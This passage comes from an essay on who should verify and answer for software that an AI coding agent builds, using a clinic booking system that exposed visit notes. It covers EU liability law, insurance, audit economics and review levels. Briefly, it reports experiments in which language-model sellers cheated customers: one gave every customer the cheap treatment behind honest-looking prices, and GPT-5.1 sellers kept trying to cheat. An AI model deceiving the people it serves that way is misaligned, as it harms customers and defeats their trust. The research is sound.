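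The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a December 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency that an organisation has to prove its security was appropriate. A breach does not by itself show that the security was inadequate. The court also held that a person's fear of future misuse of their data can count as harm.

The clinic would struggle to prove this. It has the agent's readiness report, but nobody competent examined the access rules. A dated review by a programmer would be much better evidence of reasonable care, even if the programmer had missed something subtle.

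Compensation per patient may be modest. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be enough for Facebook users who had lost control of their data but suffered no further harm. At that rate, 400 patients would receive €40,000 in total. Awards could well be higher because visit notes are far more sensitive than most of the Facebook data, though some patients would never claim.

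If the provider hosts the clinic's database, it is probably a "processor", a company that handles personal data on the controller's behalf. A processor has its own security duties, and patients can claim directly from it if it breaches them. If the clinic and the provider are both responsible, either may have to pay the full amount and then recover the other's share. The provider would no doubt reply that its terms prohibited health records, but that defence would be weaker if its platform had left the tables open by default without warning the owner.

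In the United States, patients cannot sue under HIPAA and have to rely on other grounds, such as negligence under state law. Federal courts also require a concrete injury, so a patient who cannot show that anyone misused their notes may recover nothing.

Patients also depend on the clinic having enough money to pay their claims. If an uninsured clinic has €30,000 and investigators and lawyers cost it €20,000, only €10,000 is left for claims of €40,000. The patients would bear three quarters of their loss.

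### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). A booking system that went live earlier falls under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

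The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly includes software. Its recitals add that this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud. They exclude "the mere source code of software", which counts as information. A folder of code from the agent would therefore not be a product, but the running booking system would. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

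The definition of a manufacturer covers anyone who has a product designed or made, and anyone who develops one for their own use. The clinic had an agent build a system and then used it in its business, so the clinic is probably the manufacturer, even though nobody there can read the code.

The clinic's ignorance of the defect would not be a defence. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This test is objective, and a competent programmer could have found the missing rule. The clinic also remains liable for defects caused by a lack of necessary security updates for as long as it controls the software.

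The provider's position is less clear. The recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, so a company that sells a coding agent is the agent's manufacturer. That does not necessarily make the company the manufacturer of everything the agent builds. A drill is not a component of the chairs it helps to make, and a court might treat a coding agent the same way.

Patients have a better argument if the provider hosts the booking system's database. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without that service, and the booking system needs its database. If a dangerous default setting then makes the whole system defective, the provider could be liable as the manufacturer of a component.

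Once a company is liable, it has few ways to pass the loss on to the injured person. It cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to that person, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. It also cannot reduce what it owes because somebody else failed too. A liable provider could not pay an injured patient less on the grounds that the clinic should have reviewed the code. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone they are responsible for, can reduce the compensation, and the patient in this case had nothing to review.

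The companies can still dispute how to divide the loss among themselves. National law governs how a clinic that has compensated a patient recovers money from a provider, and the ban on limiting liability by contract protects only the injured person. The €600 limit might therefore still cap what the clinic can recover from the provider.

### Which losses the directive covers

For all its advantages, the directive would not help most of the clinic's patients, because it compensates only certain kinds of harm.

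| What happens | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger reads the visit notes and patients are upset | No | A breach of privacy is not enough by itself |
| A patient develops depression because of the exposure, and a doctor certifies it | Probably | Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm |
| The system shows the wrong allergies and a patient receives a dangerous drug | Yes | Personal injury |
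| The system deletes the visit notes | No | The clinic uses the data professionally |
| An app deletes a family's private photos, and they have no copy | Yes | Destruction of private data |
| The clinic closes for a week and loses income | No | Purely financial loss |
| The clinic pays someone to rebuild the system | No | The defective product itself is excluded |

Two separate rules prevent a business from recovering its own loss under the EU directive. Only natural persons (human beings, not companies) can claim as injured persons, so a clinic that is a company has no claim. An owner who trades under their own name is a natural person, but their claim would still fail because the loss consists of money spent and income missed. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and according to the directive's recitals it does not by itself create liability.

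The owner cannot use the directive to claim for lost data either, because it excludes data used for professional purposes, even if they also have private uses. The recitals give the risk of too many lawsuits as the reason. The clinic can be liable as a manufacturer if its system injures a patient, but it cannot use the directive to recover its own €60,000 from the company whose agent wrote the code.

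### How a patient would prove a defect

Suppose instead that the system confuses two patients with the same name and shows a clinician the wrong allergies, and a drug then harms one of the patients. That patient must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. The European Union makes this easier in several steps.

1. The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the clinic to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, and to present it in an understandable form.
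2. If the clinic fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the system was defective. It also does so if the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
3. If the system was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the patient only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

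The clinic can try to rebut each presumption. But the patient does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. The clinic's owner understands the code no better than the patient does, so rebutting a presumption would probably mean hiring the kind of expert the clinic did not hire before the launch.

The patient has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the harm, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product entered use, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

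### Why the model developer is hard to reach

The clinic would have to prove more in a claim against the model developer, with which it usually has no contract. To succeed in negligence, it would generally have to show that the developer owed it a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the loss. The developer could answer that the provider wrote the agent's instructions and chose its tools, and that the same model writes sound access rules for other customers.

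Published tests support both sides' arguments. Wu and colleagues found that most of the working access-control code written by leading models was insecure, so a developer would struggle to argue that a missing access rule was unforeseeable. But the provider could have read the same results, and the developer's terms required the provider to evaluate the output. In many countries, negligence law also gives little or no compensation for purely financial loss, which is most of what the clinic has suffered.

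Product liability is not much more promising. If a model is a defective component that makes the agent defective, its developer can be liable alongside the provider, unless the developer proves that the fault lies in the design of the provider's agent. A patient would also have to show that the agent, not just the booking system it built, caused a kind of harm that the directive covers. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, likewise sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

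### The rules the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, which might have narrowed the gap by making it easier to claim for harm caused by someone's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. It would have covered any kind of harm that national law already recognised, which can include financial loss and breaches of privacy.

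The clinic would have gained less than that suggests. A coding agent that writes a booking system is not a high-risk system, so the disclosure rules would not have applied. The clinic would still have had to prove the provider was at fault, and its own contract would have remained an obstacle.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties that support the Commission's president split over reviving the proposal when the European Parliament debated AI rules on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, whose manufacturer is held liable if it explodes in someone's house. She wants a liability law that also covers the development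 and testing of AI.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who led Parliament's work on the July amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. She is right that there are many rules, though some are not yet in force. But the Act works mainly through duties and fines, and gives injured people no general right to compensation.

The new Product Liability Directive already covers house fires caused by software, so the phone charger is not quite the right comparison either. The harder cases are losses like the clinic's, which involve no injury or property damage. The law often limits compensation for such losses even when no AI is involved.

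### "The user should have checked"

Companies have already argued in their defense that the user should have checked what an AI told them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel.

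Air Canada argued that he could have found the right information on that page, and that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to think one part was more reliable than another. He received about C$812, including interest and fees.

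In June 2026 a Munich court also rejected the defence that users should have checked the AI's output. The case was about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results.

These rulings help the patients more than the clinic. Air Canada and Google both presented an AI system's statements to the public, much as the clinic offers its booking system to patients. A court would presumably be even less sympathetic to the clinic than to Air Canada if the clinic argued that a patient should have tested the access rules, since Moffatt could at least have clicked on a link.

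The clinic's own claim differs from Moffatt's because the clinic commissioned the work and accepted terms that made it responsible for reviewing the result, while Moffatt had accepted no such terms when using the chatbot. A provider could also argue that a business should expect to test software before publishing it for its patients. The British Columbia tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts, so even a case with more similar facts would have to be argued from the beginning.

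British regulators have taken a similar view of businesses that use AI with their customers. In June, Karen Croxson of the Competition and Markets Authority told a meeting in Parliament that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do, according to DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026). The DRCF is a forum of four regulators covering competition, financial services, data protection and communications.

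On 30 October the four regulators published a joint statement about personal AI agents, which may compare services, manage money or complete purchases for people. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the statement as an account of the regulators' work and of how existing law applies to these agents. The regulators then wrote to ministers on 16 November. According to DRCF (2026), their letter also set out what they expect of firms that sell the agents.

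Applying existing law avoids waiting for new legislation, but it does not settle how a client and a provider should divide a loss. An agent that books a holiday also raises different problems from one that delivers a finished system. The regulators had acknowledged some difficulty in a March paper. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes how a single agent can come under several bodies of law at once, which exposes gaps in regulation organised by sector.

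### Insurance

The clinic could also insure itself. A typical cyber policy pays for investigators, lawyers, letters to patients and some compensation claims, which together make up most of the €60,000. A general liability policy is less likely to help, because many insurers exclude data breaches. An owner who cannot read code should ask the insurer in writing whether the cyber policy covers a fault in software that an AI agent built for the clinic.

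Some insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. It applies to almost any claim connected with the use of AI. Under wording that broad, a consultant who used an AI agent to write a faulty report could be uninsured even if a person had reviewed it.

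Others sell new policies for AI failures. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced one that pays when an AI system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's share of right answers fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy requires an initial measurement, which the clinic's system lacks. Even with one, if the access rule was missing from the first day, its absence would not count as a drop in performance.

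The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that includes independent testing. The insurance mainly covers companies that sell or operate agents. A client may benefit indirectly if testing makes the agent safer or if the insurance helps the provider pay claims, but the limit in the clinic's contract would still apply.

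Insurers care about checks because expert review can reduce expected losses. Suppose a breach would cost €60,000, and a review lowers its yearly probability from 5% to 1%. The expected yearly loss falls from €3,000 to €600. An insurer that knew these figures could cut the premium by up to €2,400 a year, and at that discount a €3,000 review would pay for itself in 15 months. Insurers do not yet have many years of claims data on agent-built software, so they may find it easier to exclude the risk or charge everyone more.

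Insurers selling ordinary cyber cover usually begin with a questionnaire about backups, updates and how staff log in. The answers matter after a breach. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy because the company had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) to protect its systems, and the company agreed to the cancellation. An owner who copies answers from the agent's readiness report could lose their cover in the same way if those answers are wrong.

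## Which party should be responsible for verification?

Responsibility for verification includes doing the check, paying for it, and being liable for the loss if the check fails or never happens. Different parties can take on these three jobs. An insurer, for example, can agree to pay for a breach without having looked at the code. At a listed company, an accounting firm does the audit, the company pays the fee, and either may be liable to investors if the accounts are false. The clinic's contract gives all three jobs to the owner, who can do only a small part of the checking.

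Lotz and Wenzel (2026) argue in *Research with AI Agents* that "only those who are actually able to check can bear responsibility". They are writing about scientists, who have to vouch for their own findings. The rule works well for blame but is too strict for compensation. A hospital can reasonably pay for a surgeon's mistake that no manager could have spotted, because it chose the surgeon and has the money.

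### What a review is worth, and to whom

Suppose a breach of the booking system would cost all parties a total of $80,000, and a $3,000 review would cut the chance of a breach from 10% to 4%. The review would reduce the expected loss by $4,800, from $8,000 to $3,200, so it is worth buying.

But if the clinic bore only $10,000 of the loss and its patients bore the rest, review would reduce the clinic's expected loss by $600, from $1,000 to $400. An owner who considers only the clinic's accounts would not spend $3,000 on the review.

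| Part of the $80,000 loss that one party bears | What the review saves that party | Will it buy the review alone? |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $600 | No |
| $26,667 (a third) | $1,600 | No |
| $50,000 | $3,000 | It breaks even |
| $70,000 | $4,200 | Yes |
| $80,000 | $4,800 | Yes |

Splitting the loss equally among the clinic, the provider and the model developer can leave none of them with enough reason to pay for a review alone, because each would bear only a third of it. They could agree to share the cost of the review, but a small clinic is unlikely to negotiate with a model developer.

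Making the clinic legally liable for everything may not help either. If it has only $10,000, it can lose no more than that, so the review still saves it only $600. Compulsory insurance would change this. The insurer would have to cover the full $80,000, so a review would save it $4,800 in expected claims, and it could insist on one. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear the full risk of unchecked work, so that reckless firms cannot undercut careful ones.

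In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the loss from an accident should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. That party then has a reason to compare the cost of each precaution with the loss it prevents, and a court does not have to work out which precaution is best.

The cheapest precaution may be an automatic check by the provider. Suppose the provider spends $500,000 on a check that stops customers from publishing a database without sound access rules. If 10,000 customers hold sensitive records, the check costs $50 per customer. If it cuts the clinic's chance of a breach from 10% to 7%, it saves $2,400, or $48 for every dollar spent, compared with $1.60 for the review.

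After the automatic check, a review that lowered the chance from 7% to 4% would save another $2,400. The review costs more than that, so this clinic should no longer buy it, although a larger clinic with more to lose still might.

The provider can therefore prevent missing database rules at the lowest cost. But the owner can find out more easily than the provider whether the receptionist should have access to visit notes. Under Calabresi's principle, then, different parties are responsible for different faults, even within one system.

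### Liability or a reliable record of the work

The law could protect a client by making the seller liable for a bad result, or by ensuring that the client can see what the seller did. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compared these approaches in a 2006 model, and Dulleck and colleagues tested them in a 2011 laboratory experiment.

In the test, each customer has either a small problem or a large one, with equal probability, and does not know which. The seller finds out which it is and provides a cheap or an expensive treatment. Both treatments fix a small problem, but only the expensive one fixes a large problem. A fix is worth 10 points to the customer. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. Anyone who doesn't trade gets 1.6 points.

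Without any rule, a selfish seller provides the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 points on average. Prices are whole numbers, so a customer who wants at least 1.6 points will pay no more than 3. The seller would then earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, which is less than 1.6, so nobody trades.

*Liability* means the seller must fix the problem but may still overcharge. The customer can count on a fix and will pay up to 8 points. The seller's average cost is 4 points, so both sides gain.

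*Verifiability* means that the seller can charge only for the treatment they provided, though it may be the wrong one. Suppose the cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and sells for 6, while the expensive one costs 6 and sells for 10. The seller earns 4 points either way, so they have no reason to choose the wrong one. Customers can see this from the prices, so they trade. In theory, verifiability works as well as liability.

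At the clinic, liability would make the provider pay if the system failed to keep the notes private. Verifiability would give the owner a reliable record of the agent's work, such as a list of the 12 access rules it wrote, but the owner still would not know whether the clinic needed another rule.

The experiment had 936 participants, all students, who played for real money over 16 rounds. These are the results when each customer met one randomly chosen seller and could not recognise them later:

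| Rule | Customers who traded | Large problems that sellers undertreated | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Not possible | 84% |
| Both | 82% | Not possible | 81% |

Verifiability failed because sellers rarely set prices at which honesty would have cost them nothing. About 95% of the time, their prices made the cheap treatment more profitable. Customers without liability protection earned about 1 point per round on average, less than they would have earned by never trading.

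Competition did not solve the problem. When customers could choose among four sellers, prices fell by about 2 points and more people traded, but with no rule in force, sellers still undertreated 73% of the large problems. Letting customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds made little difference to overall gains. Even with no rule and no competition, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in every round.

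This experiment is good evidence for making sellers liable for results, but it probably overstates how well liability would work for software. The experiment prevented liable sellers from undertreating anyone, whereas a court acts late, at some expense, and only if somebody sues. Customers in the experiment also learned after each round whether the treatment had worked, while the clinic's owner might never learn that the access rules were inadequate.

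### When the expert is a language model

Erlei repeated the game in 2025 with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expert. Each market had four experts and four customers and lasted one round. In one experiment, about 300 people played as experts and about 300 as customers. In another, about 200 people faced each of three versions of the AI expert, which had instructions to maximise the earnings of the person it represented.

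With no rule, 66% of customers approached a human expert, but only 44% to 50% approached an AI expert. Markets with human experts achieved 61% of the possible income, compared with 37% to 38% for markets with AI experts. Verifiability raised these figures only slightly. Under liability, customers approached both kinds of expert equally often, and both kinds of market achieved about 84% of the possible income. But liability did not make prices fair. Under every rule, customers earned less with the basic version of the AI expert than with human experts, and the people the AI represented earned more.

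One version of the AI expert had data from 300 decisions in the human market. Under verifiability, it copied the human habit of setting prices that give the seller no reason to cheat. This reassured customers, and 67% of them approached it. It then gave them all the cheap treatment, although it earned no more by doing so. A buyer who relies on signs that usually indicate an honest human seller could wrongly trust an agent.

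Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal. Most did so, and many told it to maximise the combined earnings of both sides. Even without any rule, 80% of customers approached an expert when they could see the chosen goal, compared with 66% when it was hidden. The share of possible income that was earned rose from 52% to 74%.

Requiring providers to disclose their agents' goals might therefore have some of the same effects as liability. But customers in the experiment could trust the researchers to report the goal truthfully, while the clinic's owner cannot check a provider's claim. Even an agent instructed to serve the client can also miss an access rule.

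A second agent may not reliably choose a trustworthy provider for the owner. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets in which GPT-5.1 played both the customers and the sellers. Over 16 rounds, most AI customers learned to trade, but they responded to low prices and ignored what the sellers stood to gain by cheating. AI sellers kept trying to cheat unless instructed to consider the customer's earnings. Verifiability again worked no better than having no rule.

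In most of these games, the models had something to gain by cheating, whereas a coding agent gains nothing by forgetting an access rule. The results are therefore more relevant to the provider than to the agent, because the provider saves money by checking less.

### The case for and against each party

The table gives a rough assessment of five candidates for the clinic's system.

| Party | Competence | Access | Cost of checking | Independence | Ability to pay for a failure |
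|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Knows the clinic but not the code | Screens and ordinary settings | Low for visible behavior | Wants to open on time | Often poor |
| Provider | Knows the platform and its common faults | Usually the code and the database settings | Low per customer if automated | Checks work it sells | Good if large or insured |
| Model developer | Knows the model's general weaknesses | Usually none to the clinic's system | High for each finished product | Sells the model | Usually the best |
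| Independent reviewer | Varies, and the client can't easily tell | Whatever the others grant | High | Good, unless the seller chooses and pays them | Mostly limited to their insurance |
| Public inspector | Good if the agency can hire experts | Can have legal power to demand it | High | Best | Good, but the law may shield the agency |

**The client** decides whether to use the system. The clinic owner chose to store visit notes in it and can postpone the opening. An owner who was never held responsible could put patients' records into an unsuitable tool and leave others to pay. Letting patients claim from the clinic first is also practical, because they know the clinic and may never have heard of the provider.

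The strongest argument against making the client responsible is that the client cannot find the faults that matter most. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. That person protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

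One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors failed, and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors, although years of relying on automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

An owner who is blamed for a missing database rule is in a moral crumple zone, because clicking "publish" gave them no real control over the rule. This does not apply if the owner ignored a clear warning that strangers could read the notes.

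**The provider** has the best combination of access and low cost. It controls the default settings, sees the same fault in many customers' systems, and can block a dangerous launch. Mitchell and colleagues want oversight to be a joint effort and ask developers to make agents pause at points where people need to think. For example, the platform could block publication of the booking system until the owner says who may read the visit notes.

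A provider can also check some things once instead of for every customer. Lotz and Wenzel suggest treating tools with a fixed task like a laboratory analyser, which a laboratory validates once against reference standards and does not recheck at every use. For example, the provider could validate one module for logins and access rules and have its agent use it in every system. Someone would still have to check how the agent had connected the module to the rest of the clinic's system.

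The main objection to making the provider responsible is that it would be checking its own work. It gains when customers publish quickly, and its check could easily become another formality that reassures them. It also doesn't know what each client needs and can't control what they change later. If it were responsible for every loss, it might refuse medical customers or raise prices for everyone.

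Some providers might accept the risk voluntarily. Christian Catalini calls this "liability as a service" and expects firms that can take responsibility for their AI's work to profit, according to Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*. The clinic example suggests a limit. At a 10% risk, a warranty against the clinic's own $10,000 loss is worth about $1,000 to it, which would not pay for a $3,000 review. Patients would gain more, but they aren't buying the warranty.

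**The model developer** can reach the most people with one improvement. If its next model wrote sound access rules by default, every provider that used the model would benefit. The developer also knows more than anyone about how the model fails in tests, and it is often the richest party.

The model's developer usually doesn't see the clinic's system. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so testing before release will miss some failures. A laboratory analyser is a poor comparison because it has a fixed task, whereas a general model gets a different one each time. A developer that had to pay for every failed product would probably charge all its customers for that risk, including those who make harmless to-do lists. It is more reasonable to hold the developer responsible for concealing known weaknesses or making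 false claims about the model.

**An independent reviewer** can have the skill the owner lacks without the provider's interest in a quick sale. Among the private candidates, only this reviewer could credibly tell both the owner and the provider that they are wrong. But such people are scarce and expensive, and a freelancer who earns $3,000 from a review cannot cover an $80,000 loss without insurance. A reviewer who signs off after two hours without access to the live database becomes another moral crumple zone, taking the blame for faults they had little chance of finding.

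**A public inspector** could act for the patients, who did not choose the software and have no contract with its makers. An inspector doesn't depend on the client or the provider for future work, and the law can require both to give the inspector access to their systems.

Public inspection would be difficult because of the volume of work. Lovable alone reported more than 100,000 new applications a day. If one in 1,000 holds sensitive records and each inspection takes two working days, inspecting those applications would take 200 full-time inspectors, not counting inspections of later changes. Public inspectors would be more useful for checking samples and punishing careless reviewers.

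### Who chooses and pays the reviewer?

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the state pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The experiment tested what happens when the party under review no longer chooses and pays the reviewer.

Gujarat introduced private audits in 1996 because public inspections seemed to be failing. The system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed suitable degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could remove dishonest auditors. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), often less than it cost to take the measurements properly.

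The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees (about $900), which covered the cost of a real audit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. The researchers call these repeat visits back-checks.
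4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

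The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors. The plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly at the dirtiest sites, but the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly.

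Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say exactly how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks. A plant could bribe even an auditor with a generous fixed fee if nobody checked the auditors. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own.

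The parallel with software is closest when a provider hires someone to certify its product. The provider wants a favorable report, as the plants did, and can hire a different reviewer if it doesn't get one. A clinic owner who hires a reviewer out of concern for patients has a better motive, but that motive could change if an insurer requires a certificate before the clinic can open.

The results carry over less well in other ways. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution and often chose not to, whereas a software reviewer may honestly miss a fault, and better incentives won't help if the reviewer lacks the skill to find it. Back-checkers also knew which pollutants to measure, while two competent programmers may find different faults, so a back-check of software would have to repeat specific tests or use planted faults as well as look for new faults. Software is easier to back-check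 in one respect, because a second reviewer can examine an exact copy of what the first one saw, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

Plant owners also had a reason to care about honest reports, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one in ten plants in the year before the experiment. But no authority automatically receives a review of the clinic's software, so a clinic owner could pay for an honest report and ignore it.

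Back-checks need not cost much. If a second programmer repeated one review in five at the same $3,000 price, the average cost per clinic would rise from $3,000 to $3,600, which is still less than the $4,800 saving.

### Proposals for licensed verifiers

A licence could help clients who can't judge a reviewer's skill. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the results it wants and license private firms to work out how to achieve and check them. AI companies would have to hire one of these firms. In principle, the firms would compete to find cheaper and better methods while the government watched for lax firms.

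In 2025, a California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar system in which the state would approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. As introduced, the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury and property damage. It did not pass that year. The nonprofit Fathom, which supported the bill, promotes the idea under the name "independent verification organizations".

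These proposals mainly concern AI models and the companies that sell them. Even if the coding agent were certified, the clinic's owner would not know whether the agent had protected the visit notes. The clinic would need a licensed person to review its own system, or a provider whose certificate covered the finished applications on its platform.

Licences also raise costs. If a licensing requirement pushed the price of the review from $3,000 to $5,000, the review would cost more than the $4,800 it saves.

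The cost would affect small clients first. A hospital can add $5,000 to its budget, but a clinic that paid $200 for its system might go back to paper or put the system online without telling anyone. A shared fund could lower the price for small clinics, and certifying a provider's standard access module once would spread the cost over thousands of customers. Neither would create more experts, so a strict licence could still cause long waits.

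The most serious objection to certification is that it can shield providers from liability. Suppose the provider would bear $70,000 of the clinic's loss from a breach, and a further precaution would cut the chance of a breach from 4% to 2%. The precaution saves the provider $1,400 on average, so it will pay up to that amount. If a certificate frees the provider from liability, the precaution saves it nothing, and it has no financial reason to do more than the certificate requires, even if it learns of a new danger after it is certified.

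Supporters can reply that companies need some reward for volunteering and that courts are poor judges of technical care. A weaker reward would avoid most of the problem. A court could treat the certificate as evidence that the provider took care but still let an injured person show otherwise. The reward would also matter less if the law required certification for sensitive uses.

The auditors who misreported pollution in the Gujarat study were already certified. Licensing AI verifiers would have the same weakness if providers could choose the most lenient verifier and pay it directly.

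### Dividing the work, the cost and the liability

No single party should have all three jobs. A better division would depend on who could have prevented the particular fault.

| Fault in the booking system | Who should check for it | Who should pay for the check | Who should answer for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform publishes a database without access rules | Provider, before every launch | Provider, through its prices | Provider |
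| The owner lets the receptionist read notes they shouldn't see | Owner, after the agent raises the question | Clinic | Clinic |
| The agent protects the main page but forgets the export page | Independent reviewer, if the records are sensitive | Clinic and provider, through a fund neither controls | Mainly the provider; the reviewer too if careless |
| A later change breaks a sound rule | Provider's automatic check, then a reviewer for important changes | Clinic | Provider, unless the clinic ignored a clear warning |
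| The model has a serious weakness that its developer concealed | Model developer, in its own tests | Model developer | Model developer |

The forgotten export page is the hardest case, because the agent made the mistake but the owner chose to store medical records. Most of the loss should still fall on the provider, since it can insure itself, learn from the failure and protect its other customers. The law could cap the provider's liability at an amount it can insure, but a cap of about $600 would give it almost no reason to look for the fault. Patients should be able to claim from the clinic or the provider, whichever they can find, and those two should then settle how to split the loss.

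Some providers would respond by turning away clinics. That would be a loss if their systems were safer than the paper files or old software the clinics would otherwise use. But if a provider can't protect visit notes at a price clinics and their patients are willing to pay, it shouldn't be storing them.

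## What should the review of one delivered system contain?

The price of protecting the visit notes depends on how much of the system someone has to examine, which depends on how much harm the system could do. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (October 2026) recommends stricter review, testing and approval as the risk rises. It treats a prototype or internal tool without sensitive data as less risky than a tool that handles logins or personal information.

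### Sorting the system by consequence

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, maintains the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of security requirements for web applications. The current version, 5.0.0, has three levels, and each includes the ones below it. According to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, Level 1 contains about 20% of the requirements and is a baseline for any web application. Level 2 adds about 50% and suits most business applications with sensitive data. Level 3 adds the remaining 30%, for settings such as finance and healthcare.

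An owner could use the levels like this:

| Kind of software | Example | ASVS level | Who should review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tool | A to-do list on the owner's laptop | None, or Level 1 once it is on the internet | The owner, by using it |
| Internal tool without sensitive data | A stock list for gloves and bandages | Level 1 | Someone who can read the code, briefly |
| System holding other people's data or money | The booking system | Level 2, or Level 3 for medical records and large payments | An outside reviewer who sees the code and the live settings |
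| System that can injure | A dose calculator | Level 3, plus safety tests | Specialists in medicine as well as software |

ASVS covers only security. A dose calculator could meet every ASVS requirement and still recommend ten times the right dose, so it needs clinical testing too.

*Is vibe coding ready for prime time*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, is stricter about AI-written software. It recommends human review of the code even for internal administration tools. For healthcare platforms, it advises organisations to restrict or prohibit vibe coding and to prefer code that is written manually or thoroughly reviewed.

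At every ASVS level, the clinic must address the fault that lets someone open another patient's file by changing a number in the web address. Cornucopia's *Operation Level Access Control* reproduces the rule from the previous version of ASVS, which required protection against "viewing everyone's records" even at Level 1.

It is harder to say whether the clinic needs Level 3. OWASP's *ASVS process* recommends it for sensitive medical data, which includes visit notes. But OWASP wrote that guide for version 4, in which Level 3 added only about 20 requirements to Level 2. In version 5 it adds about 90, according to SoftwareMill's *What's New in ASVS 5.0*, so following the same advice now takes much more work. For example, according to *V8 Authorization*, a Japanese translation of the chapter on access, Level 3 requires several layers of protection for administrator access, such as repeated identity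 checks and a check on the device, even when administrators are on the clinic's own network.

Suppose the owner still wants to keep the notes in the system and can spend about $3,000 on a reviewer. The hours below are invented to show how the work might be divided, as are the hourly rates of $125 for the reviewer's time and $60 for the clinic's. Real quotes could be very different.

| Step | Who does it | Hours | Illustrative cost |
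|---|---|---|---|
| Write down permitted and forbidden outcomes | Owner | 4 | $240 |
| Collect the code, test results, assumptions and known limits | Owner, from the provider and its agent | 1 | $60 |
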